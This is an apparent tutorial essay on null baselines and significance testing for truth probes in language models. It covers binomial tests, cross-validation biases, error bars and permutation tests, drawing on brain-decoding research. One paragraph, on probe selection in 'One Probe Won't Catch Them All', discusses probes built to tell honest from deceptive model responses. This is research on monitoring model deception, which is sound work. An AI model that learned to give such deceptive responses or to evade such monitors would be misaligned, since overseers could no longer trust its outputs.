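# Null baselines for claims that a probe found truth in a language model

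## What a truth probe is and why its score needs a baseline

A truth probe is a simple classifier that predicts, from a language model's internal state, whether the statement the model has just processed is true. Researchers build these probes partly because a model's answers can be less accurate than the information inside it. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) tested LLaMA-7B on a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. It reported that a probe's accuracy at telling true answers from false ones was 40 percentage points higher than the rate at which the model itself produced true answers. The evidence for a truth probe is usually its score, the share of statements it classifies correctly. Interpreting that score requires a baseline, which is the score the same procedure would reach if some less interesting explanation were correct.

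### Activations and linear probes

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which may be words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the current numbers and adds the result back to them. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream. Within each layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The numbers for "bat" may at first reflect both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal part if "baseball" came earlier in the text.

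An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer and one token position. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) mainly examined Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, so a ten-token statement yields 320 activations. Most truth-probe studies use only activations from the final token, often the full stop. In these models, each token's activations can depend only on that token and earlier ones, so only the final token's activations can reflect the whole statement.

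Training a classifier to predict some property from activations is a general method, known as probing, which Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews along with its shortcomings. A truth probe is the case where the property is truth, and it is usually linear. Write h for the activation of a statement, m for the average activation over the training statements, and w for a list of weights, one per number in the activation. The probe's score is

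score = w · (h − m) = w₁(h₁ − m₁) + w₂(h₂ − m₂) + … + w_d(h_d − m_d),

where d is the length of the activation. A positive score means "true", a negative one "false". Passing the score through the function 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns it into a probability. The weight vector w is the probe's direction, and the score measures how far along that direction an activation lies.

There are several ways to find w. Logistic regression searches for the weights that make the training labels most probable. The difference-in-means method needs no search at all:

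w = (average activation of true statements) − (average activation of false statements).

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the true statements averaged (3, 1) and the false ones (1, 1). Then w = (2, 0), and if there are equally many of each, the overall mean is (2, 1). A new statement with activation (2.5, 4) scores 2 × 0.5 + 0 × 3 = 1, so the probe classifies it as true. The second number doesn't affect the score because its average is the same for both classes.

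In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) argued for difference-in-means because logistic regression can miss the truth direction. If the activations also vary along an unrelated feature that overlaps with truth, logistic regression adjusts its weights to cancel that feature. The adjusted weights classify the training data better but represent the truth direction less accurately. Marks and Tegmark made a similar correction when they tested a probe on its training dataset, multiplying w by the inverse of the covariance matrix, but they left it out when they tested a probe on other data.

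### How researchers score a probe

High accuracy on the training statements is almost no evidence that a probe has found truth. With 4,096 weights and 100 training statements, a linear probe can almost always reproduce the labels perfectly, even if they were assigned by coin toss. Researchers therefore report held-out accuracy, the percentage correct on statements not used in training. Marks and Tegmark, for example, trained on a random 80 percent of a dataset and tested on the other 20 percent.

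When data are scarce, k-fold cross-validation makes fuller use of them. The researcher divides the statements into k equal parts, trains the probe on all but one, tests it on the part left out, and repeats until each part has been the test set once. The reported score is the average over the k rounds. With 200 statements and k = 5, each round trains on 160 and tests on 40. Related statements should stay in the same part. *Assessing and tuning brain decoders* (2016) recommends leaving out whole blocks of correlated data, and in a truth dataset the natural block might be all the statements about one city.

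A probe's accuracy depends on the threshold it uses to separate "true" from "false", but its AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 means none, and 0 means that every false statement scores higher than every true one. The two measures can differ greatly when a probe is applied to new material. If every score shifts above the threshold, the probe labels every statement true and gets 50 percent of a balanced set right, but its AUROC may still be 1.

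Researchers usually compare either measure with the theoretical chance level, the score expected from guessing with unlimited data. It is 50 percent for two balanced classes and 20 percent for five. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers* (2016), a guide for psychiatric brain imaging, warns that these values apply only to infinitely large data sets.

Even the simplest baseline is easy to set too low. Li and colleagues trained one probe for each attention head in LLaMA-7B (one of the parallel units that make up attention in a layer) and reported 83.3 percent accuracy for the best of them, against a stated baseline of 50 percent from random guessing. Their benchmark averages 3.2 true and 4.1 false answers per question, so a classifier that always answered "false" would score about 56 percent. The best head's score is well above that, but the scores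 of many weaker heads may not exceed it.

### The claim in *The Geometry of Truth*

Marks and Tegmark's paper is the standard example of a truth-probe claim, and later work still reuses its datasets. Each dataset covers one topic and uses one fixed template.

The cities dataset consists of sentences such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine." Each city has a population above 500,000 and appears in one true and one false statement. Marks and Tegmark drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true statements, so that a sentence ending in "China" would be no more likely to be true than any other. The neg_cities dataset inserts "not" into the same sentences, which reverses their truth values. The larger_than and smaller_than datasets compare number words between fifty-one and ninety-nine, excluding multiples of ten. The 45 remaining numbers give 1,980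 ordered pairs in each dataset. The sp_en_trans dataset pairs Spanish words with correct or incorrect English meanings, as in "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'." Its negated version has 354 statements.

They trained probes on three sizes of LLaMA-2 using logistic regression, difference-in-means and contrast-consistent search, which needs no truth labels. To choose where to probe, they swapped single activations between a prompt with a true statement and one with a false statement, and looked for positions where the swap changed the model's true-or-false answer. In the 13-billion-parameter model, this led them to layer 15, at the full stop.

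The striking result was transfer, which means training a probe on one set of statements and testing it unchanged on another. In the two larger models, probes that had seen only comparisons of numbers classified more than 95 percent of the Spanish translations correctly, whichever training method Marks and Tegmark used. Not every transfer went so well. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, sets out some of the published accuracies for the difference-in-means probes:

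| Training data | Test data | 13B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| larger_than and smaller_than | sp_en_trans | 97% | 97% |
| cities and neg_cities | neg_sp_en_trans | 96% | 99% |
| cities only | neg_cities | 75% | 37% |
| larger_than only | smaller_than | 7% | 55% |

A probe with no information would have scored about 50 percent, so the probe that scored 7 percent in the table had found something that strongly predicted the labels, but in reverse. A probe that detected whether the first number was larger would produce this pattern, because it would be right about "x is larger than y" and wrong about "x is smaller than y". Training on both datasets together removes that shortcut, which is why Marks and Tegmark recommended such pairings.

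They concluded that large enough models "linearly represent the truth or falsehood of factual statements." Their evidence was the transfer results, plots in which true and false statements formed separate clusters, and interventions on the activations. They also conceded that simple, uncontroversial statements cannot be used to distinguish truth from related properties, such as being commonly believed.

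Later work has narrowed the claim. Poulis and colleagues trained probes at every layer and found that those trained on affirmative statements about cities reached near-perfect AUROC on such statements from layer 4 onwards, but scored close to 0 on negated statements between layers 4 and 10. The same kind of probe worked on both only in the middle layers. Probes also failed to generalize to harder material, such as arithmetic with several operations or counting how many of five cities are in a given country. A researcher who tested only affirmative sentences at layer 6 would have seen an almost perfect score and misunderstood what it measured.

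### What "better than chance" leaves open

To say that a probe beats chance is to reject one null hypothesis, that its answers are no better than guesses. The general difficulty, according to Garg, is that a probe score has no fixed meaning, since the same number can be impressive on one dataset and trivial on another.

The first mundane explanation for a high score is luck, since a probe that guesses will sometimes do well on a finite set of held-out statements. A lucky score is more likely to be reported if a researcher tried many layers, positions and settings and reported the best. The probe may also have memorized which label goes with which item, without learning any general notion of truth, if the same items recur in the training and test statements. The way Marks and Tegmark sampled their false countries guards against one version of this. The wording of the statements may also give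 the answer away, as it does in the two number datasets, where Garg found that a classifier with no access to the model does almost perfectly. Finally, the probe may have found a property that the model does compute but that only correlates with truth in the data at hand. Marks and Tegmark suggest "close association", the sense in which Beijing and China belong together, which would correlate with truth in the cities dataset and with falsehood in neg_cities.

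Each of these explanations predicts a different score, so each needs its own baseline, and ruling out one does little to rule out the others. For example, if a probe scores 64 percent on 10,000 held-out statements, luck is not a reasonable explanation, but the score may still come from the statements' wording, and adding more statements would not rule that out.

The number of baselines a study needs depends on what it claims, and papers in this literature tend to conflate four claims of increasing strength. The weakest is that truth labels can be predicted from activations. This claim is about a statistical relation in a particular kind of data, and a sound held-out test can establish it.

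A stronger claim is that the model adds something to the input. The model can make information about a statement's truth easier for a simple classifier to use, although its activations are computed from the text and cannot contain more of that information than the text does. For example, a simple classifier cannot determine which country Sevastopol is in from the spelling of its name. If a simple classifier succeeds on the activations and fails on the words, the difference comes from the model's training.

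An even stronger claim is that the property is truth, rather than being commonly believed, being verifiable, or some association that happens to line up with truth. A single dataset can rarely settle this, because another property that matches truth on every statement in the dataset will produce the same score.

The strongest claim is that the model uses the property in producing its output. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses criteria, proposed by Harding in 2023, under which a system represents something only if it uses the information its activations carry to perform its task. Probe accuracy is not direct evidence of such use. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats inferring "the network computes it" from "a linear probe can decode it" as a distinct type of error, a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim made.

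### Why neuroscience is a guide

Neuroscientists had this problem first. In brain decoding, also called multivariate pattern analysis, a scanner records activity in many small volumes of brain tissue, called voxels, while a person looks at pictures or performs a task. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) describes the usual procedure, in which each trial becomes a point in a space with one dimension per voxel. Researchers train a linear classifier to separate two conditions on part of the data, test it on the rest, and compare its accuracy, averaged over repeated splits, with chance. A truth probe uses the same procedure, with activations in place of voxels and statements in place of trials.

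The recordings are high-dimensional, and there are few trials. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, collected 642 neuroimaging studies and found a median sample size of 89. Truth-probe datasets are often larger. For example, Poulis and colleagues trained on 1,116 city statements. But Li and colleagues cited their method's ability to locate truthful directions with as few as 40 samples as an advantage.

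Neuroscience has also had well-known false positives. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses of the time found voxels that appeared to respond, because they tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes this study and the field's later problems with small samples and with analyses that used the same data twice, and reports similar failures in work on artificial neural networks.

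Brain decoding research gives reason for caution about concluding that a model uses the information a probe decodes. Ease of decoding was a poor guide to where the brain encodes motion. Ritchie and colleagues point out that the direction of motion is easier to decode from the primary visual cortex than from area MT+, although most cells in MT+ encode direction and fewer than half of those in the primary visual cortex are sensitive to motion.

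The parallel has limits, mostly in the prober's favour. A researcher can randomize a network's weights and repeat the whole analysis with little effort, but nobody can scramble a brain's connections and scan it again. Some recent truth-probe work also uses the same statistical practices. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), for example, tests its truth axis on held-out data against a shuffled-label baseline that accounts for the choice of layer.

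### A running example

An invented experiment illustrates these difficulties together. A researcher splits 200 short factual statements into 100 for training and 100 held out, with 50 true and 50 false in each set. At each of the language model's 32 layers, the researcher trains a linear probe on the final-token activations from the training statements and tests it on the held-out ones. The best of the 32 probes classifies 64 of the held-out statements correctly, and the researcher reports an accuracy of 64 percent against a chance level of 50 percent.

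The training and test statements do not overlap, and the classes are balanced, so always answering "true" would score 50 percent. But the researcher used the same 100 held-out statements to choose the layer and to measure the probe's accuracy at that layer.

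## How far accuracy strays from 50 percent when there is nothing to find

A probe that has learned nothing about truth will rarely score exactly 50 percent on a test set. On 100 statements, half of them true, guessing gets exactly 50 right only about 8 percent of the time. The 64 percent in the running example therefore has to be compared with the full distribution of scores that guessing can produce. For the simplest kind of test, that distribution can be calculated by treating each answer as a coin toss.

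### The binomial null

Suppose a researcher trains a probe, fixes its weights, and only then tests it on n statements that are independent of one another and of the training data. If the probe is only guessing, each answer has a probability of one half of being correct, whatever happened on the others, and the number of correct answers, X, behaves like the number of heads in n tosses of a fair coin. The probability of getting k or more right is

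P(X ≥ k) = [C(n, k) + C(n, k + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i statements out of n. If k is the number the probe actually got right, this probability is the p-value: the chance, if the null hypothesis holds, of a score at least as high as the observed one.

Each answer counts as 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, with equal probability, so its variance is 1/4. The variances of n independent answers add up to n/4. Accuracy is the total divided by n, so its variance is n/4 divided by n², or 1/(4n), and its standard deviation is 0.5/√n. This is 5 percentage points for 100 statements, and halving it requires four times as many statements.

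In the running example, 64 correct out of 100 is 2.8 standard deviations above 50. The exact p-value is about 0.003, meaning that guessing would do this well about once in 300 attempts. That figure applies only if the researcher chose the layer in advance, but here the researcher took the best of 32. Even for a single layer chosen in advance, a 95 percent confidence interval for the probe's true accuracy runs from roughly 54 to 73 percent, so the probe could be almost useless or fairly good.

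The significance of a probe's accuracy depends on the size of the test set. An accuracy of 64 percent has a p-value of 0.11 with 25 statements and 0.03 with 50.

If the test set contains exactly as many true as false statements, the accuracy of a guessing probe that favours one answer varies less than the formula predicts. On 100 statements, a probe that answers "true" 80 percent of the time has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points instead of 5, and one that always answers "true" scores exactly 50 percent every time. The binomial p-value is therefore conservative. For AUROC, the standard deviation of an uninformative probe's score is √[(a + b + 1)/(12ab)] with a true statements and b false ones. With 50 of each, this is 0.058, so an uninformative probe will exceed an AUROC of 0.59 about one time in twenty.

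### Noise that scores 70 percent

The best-known demonstration of this in neuroscience is *Exceeding chance level by chance* (Combrisson and Jerbi, 2015). They generated 100 datasets of Gaussian random noise, divided each at random into two or four classes, and trained standard classifiers to tell the classes apart. The number of samples ranged from 24 to 500. There was nothing to learn, because all the classes came from the same distribution. With fewer than 100 samples, the classifiers still reached accuracies as high as 70 percent on two classes and 50 percent on four.

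The result held for three common classifiers (linear discriminant analysis, naive Bayes and support vector machines). Using five cross-validation folds instead of ten made little difference. Leave-one-out cross-validation, where each fold is a single sample, made the scatter in accuracy worse, and repeating the cross-validation up to 20 times hardly reduced it. Combrisson and Jerbi also tested real recordings of brain activity from before a stimulus appeared, taken from four people with magnetoencephalography and four with electrodes inside the skull. They trained a classifier to predict labels that this activity could not reflect, and accuracy again strayed far from chance when there were few trials.

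These deviations from 50 percent are no larger than coin tossing predicts. With 24 samples, the binomial probability of getting at least 17 correct (71 percent) is about 0.03, so around three in 100 noise datasets should reach that accuracy.

Combrisson and Jerbi's practical contribution was a table of the accuracies needed for significance at various sample sizes. For 40 samples and p < 0.001, their methods section gives a threshold of 70 percent, but their table gives 75. The table is closer. Random guessing gets 28 or more out of 40 correct (70 percent) with probability 0.008, which is eight times too high. Even 30 correct (75 percent) has a p-value of 0.0011, so a classifier needs 31, or 77.5 percent. To be significant, a result must exceed the tabled value. *Machine learning and EEG can classify passive viewing of discrete categories*, which uses the same formula on recordings of 200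 trials, likewise states that accuracy "must be above" 56 percent for significance at the 0.05 level.

Recomputing from the binomial formula gives the smallest scores that do qualify for a two-class problem:

| Test statements | Standard deviation | p < 0.05 | p < 0.01 | p < 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.2 points | 15 (75%) | 16 (80%) | 18 (90%) |
| 40 | 7.9 points | 26 (65%) | 28 (70%) | 31 (77.5%) |
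| 100 | 5.0 points | 59 (59%) | 63 (63%) | 66 (66%) |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 113 (56.5%) | 117 (58.5%) | 123 (61.5%) |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 269 (53.8%) | 277 (55.4%) | 286 (57.2%) |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 527 (52.7%) | 538 (53.8%) | 550 (55.0%) |

The accuracy that a result must exceed is sometimes called the empirical chance level. The name is a little misleading, because a guesser's expected score is 50 percent at every sample size, even when the threshold is 58 percent, as it is for 100 samples. The thresholds come from an ordinary significance test against 50 percent, so anyone who already runs such a test learns nothing new from them. Combrisson and Jerbi, however, listed 15 brain-decoding studies that in their view had not accounted for sample size when assessing accuracy.

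Researchers also disagree about the cause. Combrisson and Jerbi wrote that small samples approximate true randomness badly. *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* rejects this explanation, because in its simulations on noise a plain split into training and test data showed no deviation from chance at any sample size. Accuracy was too high only when the validation procedure pooled training and test data. The two positions are easier to reconcile if we separate the average from the spread. A sound procedure averages 50 percent accuracy over many noise datasets, however small they are. But a researcher has only one dataset, and with 40 test statements the accuracy on it will often be 8 points away from 50 percent.

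### Why cross-validated scores follow a different distribution

The binomial formula assumes that whether one answer is correct is independent of whether any other is. This holds when a fixed probe is scored on a fresh test set, but not under cross-validation, even if the statements themselves are independent.

Under the null hypothesis, labels are effectively coin tosses. If two statements have similar activations and fall in different cross-validation folds, each one's label helps train the probe that classifies the other. This makes a correct classification more likely for both when their labels match and less likely when they differ. Correct answers therefore cluster, which widens the spread of accuracy scores. The training sets also overlap heavily. With 200 statements and five folds, any two training sets share 120 of their 160 statements.

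In *Biased binomial assessment of cross-validated estimation of classification accuracies*, Noirhomme, Lesenfants and colleagues (2014) generated 10,000 random datasets for each of several set-ups, with 30, 50 or 100 trials, and counted how often a binomial test declared the cross-validated accuracy significant at the 5 percent level. A valid test would do so 5 percent of the time. With leave-one-out cross-validation the rate was 8 to 10 percent. With ten folds, repeated ten times on different partitions, it was 7 percent, and with five folds it was about 5 percent. With two folds it was 1 percent or less, because repeating a two-fold split averages out some of the chance variation and makes the distribution of accuracies narrower than the binomial. When they instead trained on one dataset and tested on a second, independent one, the accuracies matched the binomial distribution.

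The false-positive rate also depended on the number of features. With 100 trials, leave-one-out cross-validation and a support vector machine, it was 13 percent for 40 features, 5 percent for 4,000 and 2 percent for 10,000. The binomial test happened to work at 4,000 features, but it is risky to assume that it also works for a truth probe with 4,096 weights. The simulated features were independent random bits, while the numbers in an activation are correlated, so 4,096 of them may act like far fewer.

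The binomial test has produced errors in both directions on real data. Noirhomme and colleagues re-examined an experiment in which 16 patients with severe brain damage tried to answer questions through recordings of their brain activity, with four possible responses and a chance level of 25 percent. Three patients had passed the binomial test with 7 or 8 correct trials out of 14. Only one of the three remained significant under a test that repeats the whole analysis, including cross-validation, with shuffled labels. In a second study, of 14 people with Parkinson's disease and 15 without, an accuracy of 62 percent fell short of the binomial threshold of 66 percent but passed the shuffling test.

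In *Classification-based Tests for Neuroimaging Data Analysis*, Ali and Olivetti found the same inflation in simulations with 10 to 100 examples, and it grew with the number of folds. The binomial test also missed fewer real effects than the shuffling test, as expected of a test that rejects the null hypothesis too readily.

A cruder mistake is to count repetitions as new data. Suppose a probe averages 56 percent over ten repetitions of cross-validation on 100 statements. The binomial p-value for 56 correct out of 100 is 0.14. If the researcher pools the predictions as 560 correct out of 1,000, the p-value drops below 0.0001, although there are still only 100 statements. *The Statistical Analysis of Multi-Voxel Patterns in Functional Imaging* tested practices of this kind on 1,000 simulated datasets with no signal, and found that common uses of the binomial test and the t-test gave false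 positives far more often than the nominal 5 percent.

Treating cross-validation folds as independent is common well beyond brain imaging. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 210 studies from high-impact journals that had used cross-validation to compare models' performance, and found that 97 percent applied tests that make this assumption. In simulations, such tests had an average false positive rate of 19 percent after one round of ten-fold cross-validation, and the rate rose towards 100 percent with more repetitions. These figures concern comparisons between two classifiers, not between a classifier and chance, so they are relevant to a truth-probe study whenever it claims that one layer or training method beats another.

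A researcher who wants to keep the binomial formula can set aside a test set, but this leaves less data for training. Independent validation also keeps the formula, and von Oertzen, Diemerling and von Oertzen (2026) provide software for it in *How to Use Independent Validation in Python*. The probe starts from a handful of statements, classifies the next batch, and only then adds that batch to its training data. Because each statement is classified before its label is used for training, a guesser's score follows the binomial distribution. However, the early predictions come from a badly trained probe and lower the average accuracy. Von Oertzen and colleagues correct for this by fitting a curve, a − b/n, to the accuracy at each training size n, where a estimates the accuracy the probe would reach with unlimited training data.

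### Scores that fall below chance

Brain-decoding researchers sometimes find accuracies of 40 percent or lower where they expected at least 50. Cross-validation can produce these scores from data with no signal in at least two ways, so a low score doesn't by itself show that the classifier has learned something real but assigned the labels the wrong way round.

Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues (2016) showed in *Classification based hypothesis testing in neuroscience* that when samples are few and effects weak, the distribution of cross-validated accuracies is skewed, with a peak above 50 percent and a long tail well below it. The tail arises because the training and test sets are two parts of one dataset. If the test statements in a class average above the mean for the whole class, the training statements in that class must average below it.

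For a difference-in-means probe the effect is easy to derive. Imagine activations with a single number, and let D be the difference between the average true and the average false statement in the whole dataset. With k equal folds, each containing the same number of true and false statements,

D = [(k − 1)/k] × D_train + (1/k) × D_test.

If the two classes have the same overall average, D is zero, so D_train = −D_test/(k − 1). With five folds, the training difference is a quarter the size of the test difference and has the opposite sign. The probe takes its direction from D_train, so it points the wrong way for the statements left out. This happens in every fold, so averaging over the folds doesn't help.

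Etzel (2016), in a blog post on the work of Jamalabadi and colleagues, used 12 examples in each of two classes to show how accuracy can fall below chance. When four examples from each class were held out for testing, the class with the higher average in the training set had the lower average in the test set, and only one of the eight test examples was classified correctly. Over many noise datasets, the expected accuracy is still 50 percent if each fold is balanced, because a larger number of slightly high scores offsets the occasional very low ones. This skew makes tests that assume a symmetric, bell-shaped distribution unreliable. Etzel accepted the mechanism as a plausible explanation of below-chance results but doubted the shape of some of the null distributions that Jamalabadi and colleagues reported, and suspected a problem with their shuffling method.

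The second mechanism, class imbalance in the training set, pushes even the average accuracy below chance. Leaving one true statement out of a set of 50 true and 50 false ones means the probe trains on 49 true and 50 false. A probe that finds no useful signal tends to predict the majority class, so it tends to label the left-out true statement "false". When the left-out statement is false, the majority class is "true", and the probe again tends to predict the wrong label.

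Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, ran logistic regression on random data with this method and got an average AUROC of 0.23, where a fair evaluation would give 0.5. Random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which rely less on the class average, scored 0.48. To show how much information leaks, Austin and colleagues built a dummy classifier that ignores the data and outputs the negative of the average training label, and it gets a perfect AUROC of 1 on any dataset. They correct the bias by removing one random training item whose label is the opposite of the left-out item's. This restores the class balance and brings the average AUROC on random data back to 0.5. Using folds with exactly equal class proportions also removes the bias. Rebalancing improved results on real data too, raising the median AUROC of logistic regression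 across 49 public datasets from 0.74 to 0.81.

A truth-probe researcher who sees 35 percent accuracy in leave-one-out cross-validation should therefore not flip the sign and report 65 percent. Etzel regards accuracies far below chance as a sign that something is wrong and recommends first checking the labels and the balance of the folds. Marks and Tegmark's larger_than probe scored 7 percent on smaller_than, but neither mechanism can explain that reversal because they trained on one whole dataset and tested on another.

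### Error bars and the shrinking of reported accuracy

Sampling noise also shifts the score of a probe that works. Varoquaux simulated a classifier with a true accuracy of 75 percent and compared its cross-validated score with its accuracy on 10,000 new samples. By the binomial formula, 90 percent of scores on 100 independent test items should fall within about 7 points of the true accuracy. Cross-validation on 100 samples was off by about 10 points in either direction, and errors on real brain scans were at least as large. Varoquaux gives a rule of thumb of ±15 points for 30 samples, ±10 for 100, ±6 for 300 and ±3 for 1,000, and warns that correlated observations can increase the error.

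Many papers attach much smaller error bars. The usual method takes the accuracies of the separate folds and computes their standard error, which is their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of folds. This again treats the folds as independent. Varoquaux compared the resulting error bars with the actual errors in the simulations, for leave-one-out cross-validation and for 50 random splits that each held out 20 percent of the data:

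| Samples | Leave-one-out: calculated | Leave-one-out: actual | 50 splits: calculated | 50 splits: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±13.8 | ±18.9 | ±3.4 | ±15.3 |
| 100 | ±7.4 | ±10.3 | ±2.0 | ±8.1 |
| 300 | ±4.1 | ±5.9 | ±1.1 | ±4.1 |
| 1,000 | ±2.2 | ±2.9 | ±0.6 | ±2.1 |

The random splits gave slightly better estimates of accuracy but far worse estimates of error. Each additional split shrinks the computed standard error, which is divided by the square root of the number of splits, but it reuses the same 100 samples. If a truth-probe paper reports "78 ± 2 percent over 50 random splits" of a small dataset, the ± 2 may measure how much the splits agree with one another, and accuracy on new statements could easily be 70 percent.

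Large errors do more harm once journals and researchers select among results. Varoquaux plotted reported accuracy against sample size for studies collected in several reviews of brain imaging. In most of the reviews, the typical accuracy was lower in larger studies, although more data should make a classifier better.

Selective publication can by itself make reported accuracy fall as the number of test statements grows. Suppose that every probe in a field has a true accuracy of 55 percent, and that only results significant at the 5 percent level are published. A study with 40 test statements needs at least 26 correct answers to reach significance. About 13 percent of such studies will succeed, with an average accuracy of 68 percent. A study with 1,000 statements needs at least 527 correct answers, and 93 percent of such studies will succeed, with an average accuracy of 55 percent. Published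 accuracy would then fall from 68 to 55 percent with sample size, even though the probes were equally accurate. If the probes had no information, 4 percent of the small studies would still reach significance, with an average accuracy of 67 percent. Published accuracy in a literature of small studies is therefore very weak evidence that there is anything to find.

Varoquaux offers this only as a possible explanation. Larger studies may also recruit more varied patients or combine scans from different machines, which could make prediction harder. But Varoquaux cites an autism study in which pooling data across sites improved prediction. The depression studies didn't show the decline, but none of them had a large sample. I know of no reason why truth probes would be exempt from the same selection. A researcher can try a new probe in minutes, which makes it easier to leave the failures unreported.

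### Which truth-probe studies are exposed

Deception research has the smallest test sets. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trains probes for the model Gemma 2 9B IT on datasets of about 200 factual statements. To pick the probe that does best on average, it sets aside 25 honest and 25 deceptive responses from each of three evaluation datasets. For a probe that guesses at random on 50 responses, the standard deviation is 7 points for accuracy and 0.08 for AUROC. Averaging over three such sets reduces these to about 4 points and 0.05, so differences of a few points between candidate probes could easily be luck. That luck could affect which probe is chosen, but the final scores come from separate samples.

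A small training set is less of a problem, because it makes a probe worse but doesn't make a bad probe look good on an independent test. Li and colleagues claim that 40 samples are enough to locate a truthful direction, and those are training samples. If a researcher then tests the direction on 1,000 new statements, the standard deviation of accuracy under guessing is 1.6 percentage points, regardless of how many statements were used to find the direction.

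Accuracy also varies more by chance than the number of statements suggests when the statements are related. If the test items come in groups of m, and correct answers within a group have a correlation of r, the variance of the accuracy grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. For 200 deception prompts written as 20 variations on each of 10 scenarios, with a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 6.7. The prompts are then equivalent to about 30 independent ones, and the standard deviation is 9 points instead of 3.5. Statements in the larger_than dataset also overlap, since each number occurs in 88 of them. Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues (2018) studied a related problem in *Multivariate classification of neuroimaging data with nested subclasses*, where each class consists of several subclasses, such as individual people who contributed many trials each. This structure can raise a linear classifier's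 accuracy beyond what the difference between the classes warrants, and the bias shrinks as the number of subclasses increases. For a truth dataset, adding topics therefore helps more than adding statements on the same topics.

Luck does not plausibly explain the strongest published transfer results. For example, Marks and Tegmark's probe for the 13-billion-parameter model scored 96 percent on negated Spanish translations. Guessing on 354 independent statements gives a standard deviation of 2.7 points, so the result is 17 standard deviations above chance. It would still be 12 standard deviations above chance if the statements came in perfectly correlated pairs.

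## Permutation tests with shuffled labels

The binomial formula assumes that a probe's answers are independent, but under cross-validation they are not. In a permutation test, which doesn't use the formula, the researcher shuffles the labels "true" and "false" among the statements to break any link between labels and activations, then reruns the whole analysis and records the score. The scores from many repetitions give the null distribution for that dataset and procedure.

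*Permutation Tests for Classification* (Golland and Fischl, 2003) applies the method to classifiers of brain images. The study had so few scans that it needed cross-validation, whose overlapping rounds ruled out an ordinary standard error. *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (Ojala and Garriga, 2010) examines the same test for classifiers in general and adds a second test that shuffles the data instead of the labels.

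### The procedure

For a truth probe, the test has five steps:

1. Train and score the probe with the real labels. Call the score t.
2. Shuffle the labels among the statements, leaving the activations where they are.
3. Train a new probe on the shuffled labels and score it against the shuffled labels, using the same data splits and settings.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are B null scores.
5. Count the null scores that are at least as high as t. If there are b of them, then p = (1 + b)/(B + 1).

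Step 3 has to include every choice that depended on the labels. If the researcher tuned the probe's regularization or chose its layer to get the best accuracy, each shuffle needs its own tuning and layer choice. Lai, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Covariance-based analysis of spindle-band EEG during declarative and non-declarative odor cueing*, followed this procedure for a classifier that had to tell from sleeping people's recordings whether they were receiving an odour or plain air. They shuffled each participant's labels 1,000 times and repeated the full cross-validation each time, on the same splits as the real analysis, which meant training 25,000 classifiers per participant for each condition. Truth probes usually need little extra computation. Activations don't depend on the labels, so the language model has to process each statement only once, and a difference-in-means probe takes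 almost no time to refit.

In the running example, suppose the researcher had fixed the layer in advance and shuffled the labels 999 times, and three of the shuffled probes got at least 64 of the 100 held-out statements right. Then p = 4/1,000 = 0.004. The binomial test gave about 0.003, and the two should agree here because the test set is separate. Noirhomme and colleagues found that they can differ under cross-validation.

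### Why the formula adds one

If the null hypothesis holds, the real labelling is just another random labelling, so the observed score is equally likely to take any rank when ranked with the B null scores. Without ties, the probability that at most b null scores match or exceed the observed score is therefore (b + 1)/(B + 1). Ties make the test slightly conservative.

Golland and Fischl used the plain proportion b/B, as many researchers still do. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, showed that this rejects a true null hypothesis too often. At significance level α, the actual false positive rate is

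(⌊Bα⌋ + 1)/(B + 1),

where ⌊Bα⌋ is Bα rounded down. With 20 shuffles and α = 0.05, the rate is 2/21, or 9.5 percent. With 1,000 shuffles it is 5.1 percent, which hardly matters. But at α = 0.001, even 1,000 shuffles give a rate of 0.2 percent, twice what it should be.

The error becomes serious when a researcher runs many tests. Phipson and Smyth describe an analysis of 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 will get a p-value of exactly zero, and those p-values stay at zero after any correction for multiple tests. LLaMA-7B has 1,024 attention heads, so a researcher who tested each with 1,000 shuffles should expect about one p-value of zero by chance alone.

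Because one is added to both the numerator and the denominator, p can never fall below 1/(B + 1) with B shuffles. Reaching 0.05 therefore takes at least 19 shuffles, and reaching 0.001 takes at least 999. The test is still valid with a small B, but it has less power and its p-value depends more on which shuffles were drawn. For a p-value near 0.05, the standard deviation across random sets of shuffles is about 0.015 with 200 shuffles and 0.007 with 1,000. A result of p = 0.04 from 200 shuffles could easily be 0.06 with a different random seed.

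The number of possible labellings also limits how small p can be. Ten statements, five of them true, have only 252 labellings, so p cannot be lower than 1/252, however many shuffles are run. With so few labellings, random shuffles will sometimes reproduce the original one, and the formula then gives a p-value slightly larger than the exact one. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves when the formula is exact and shows that it amounts to counting the original labelling as one of the permutations.

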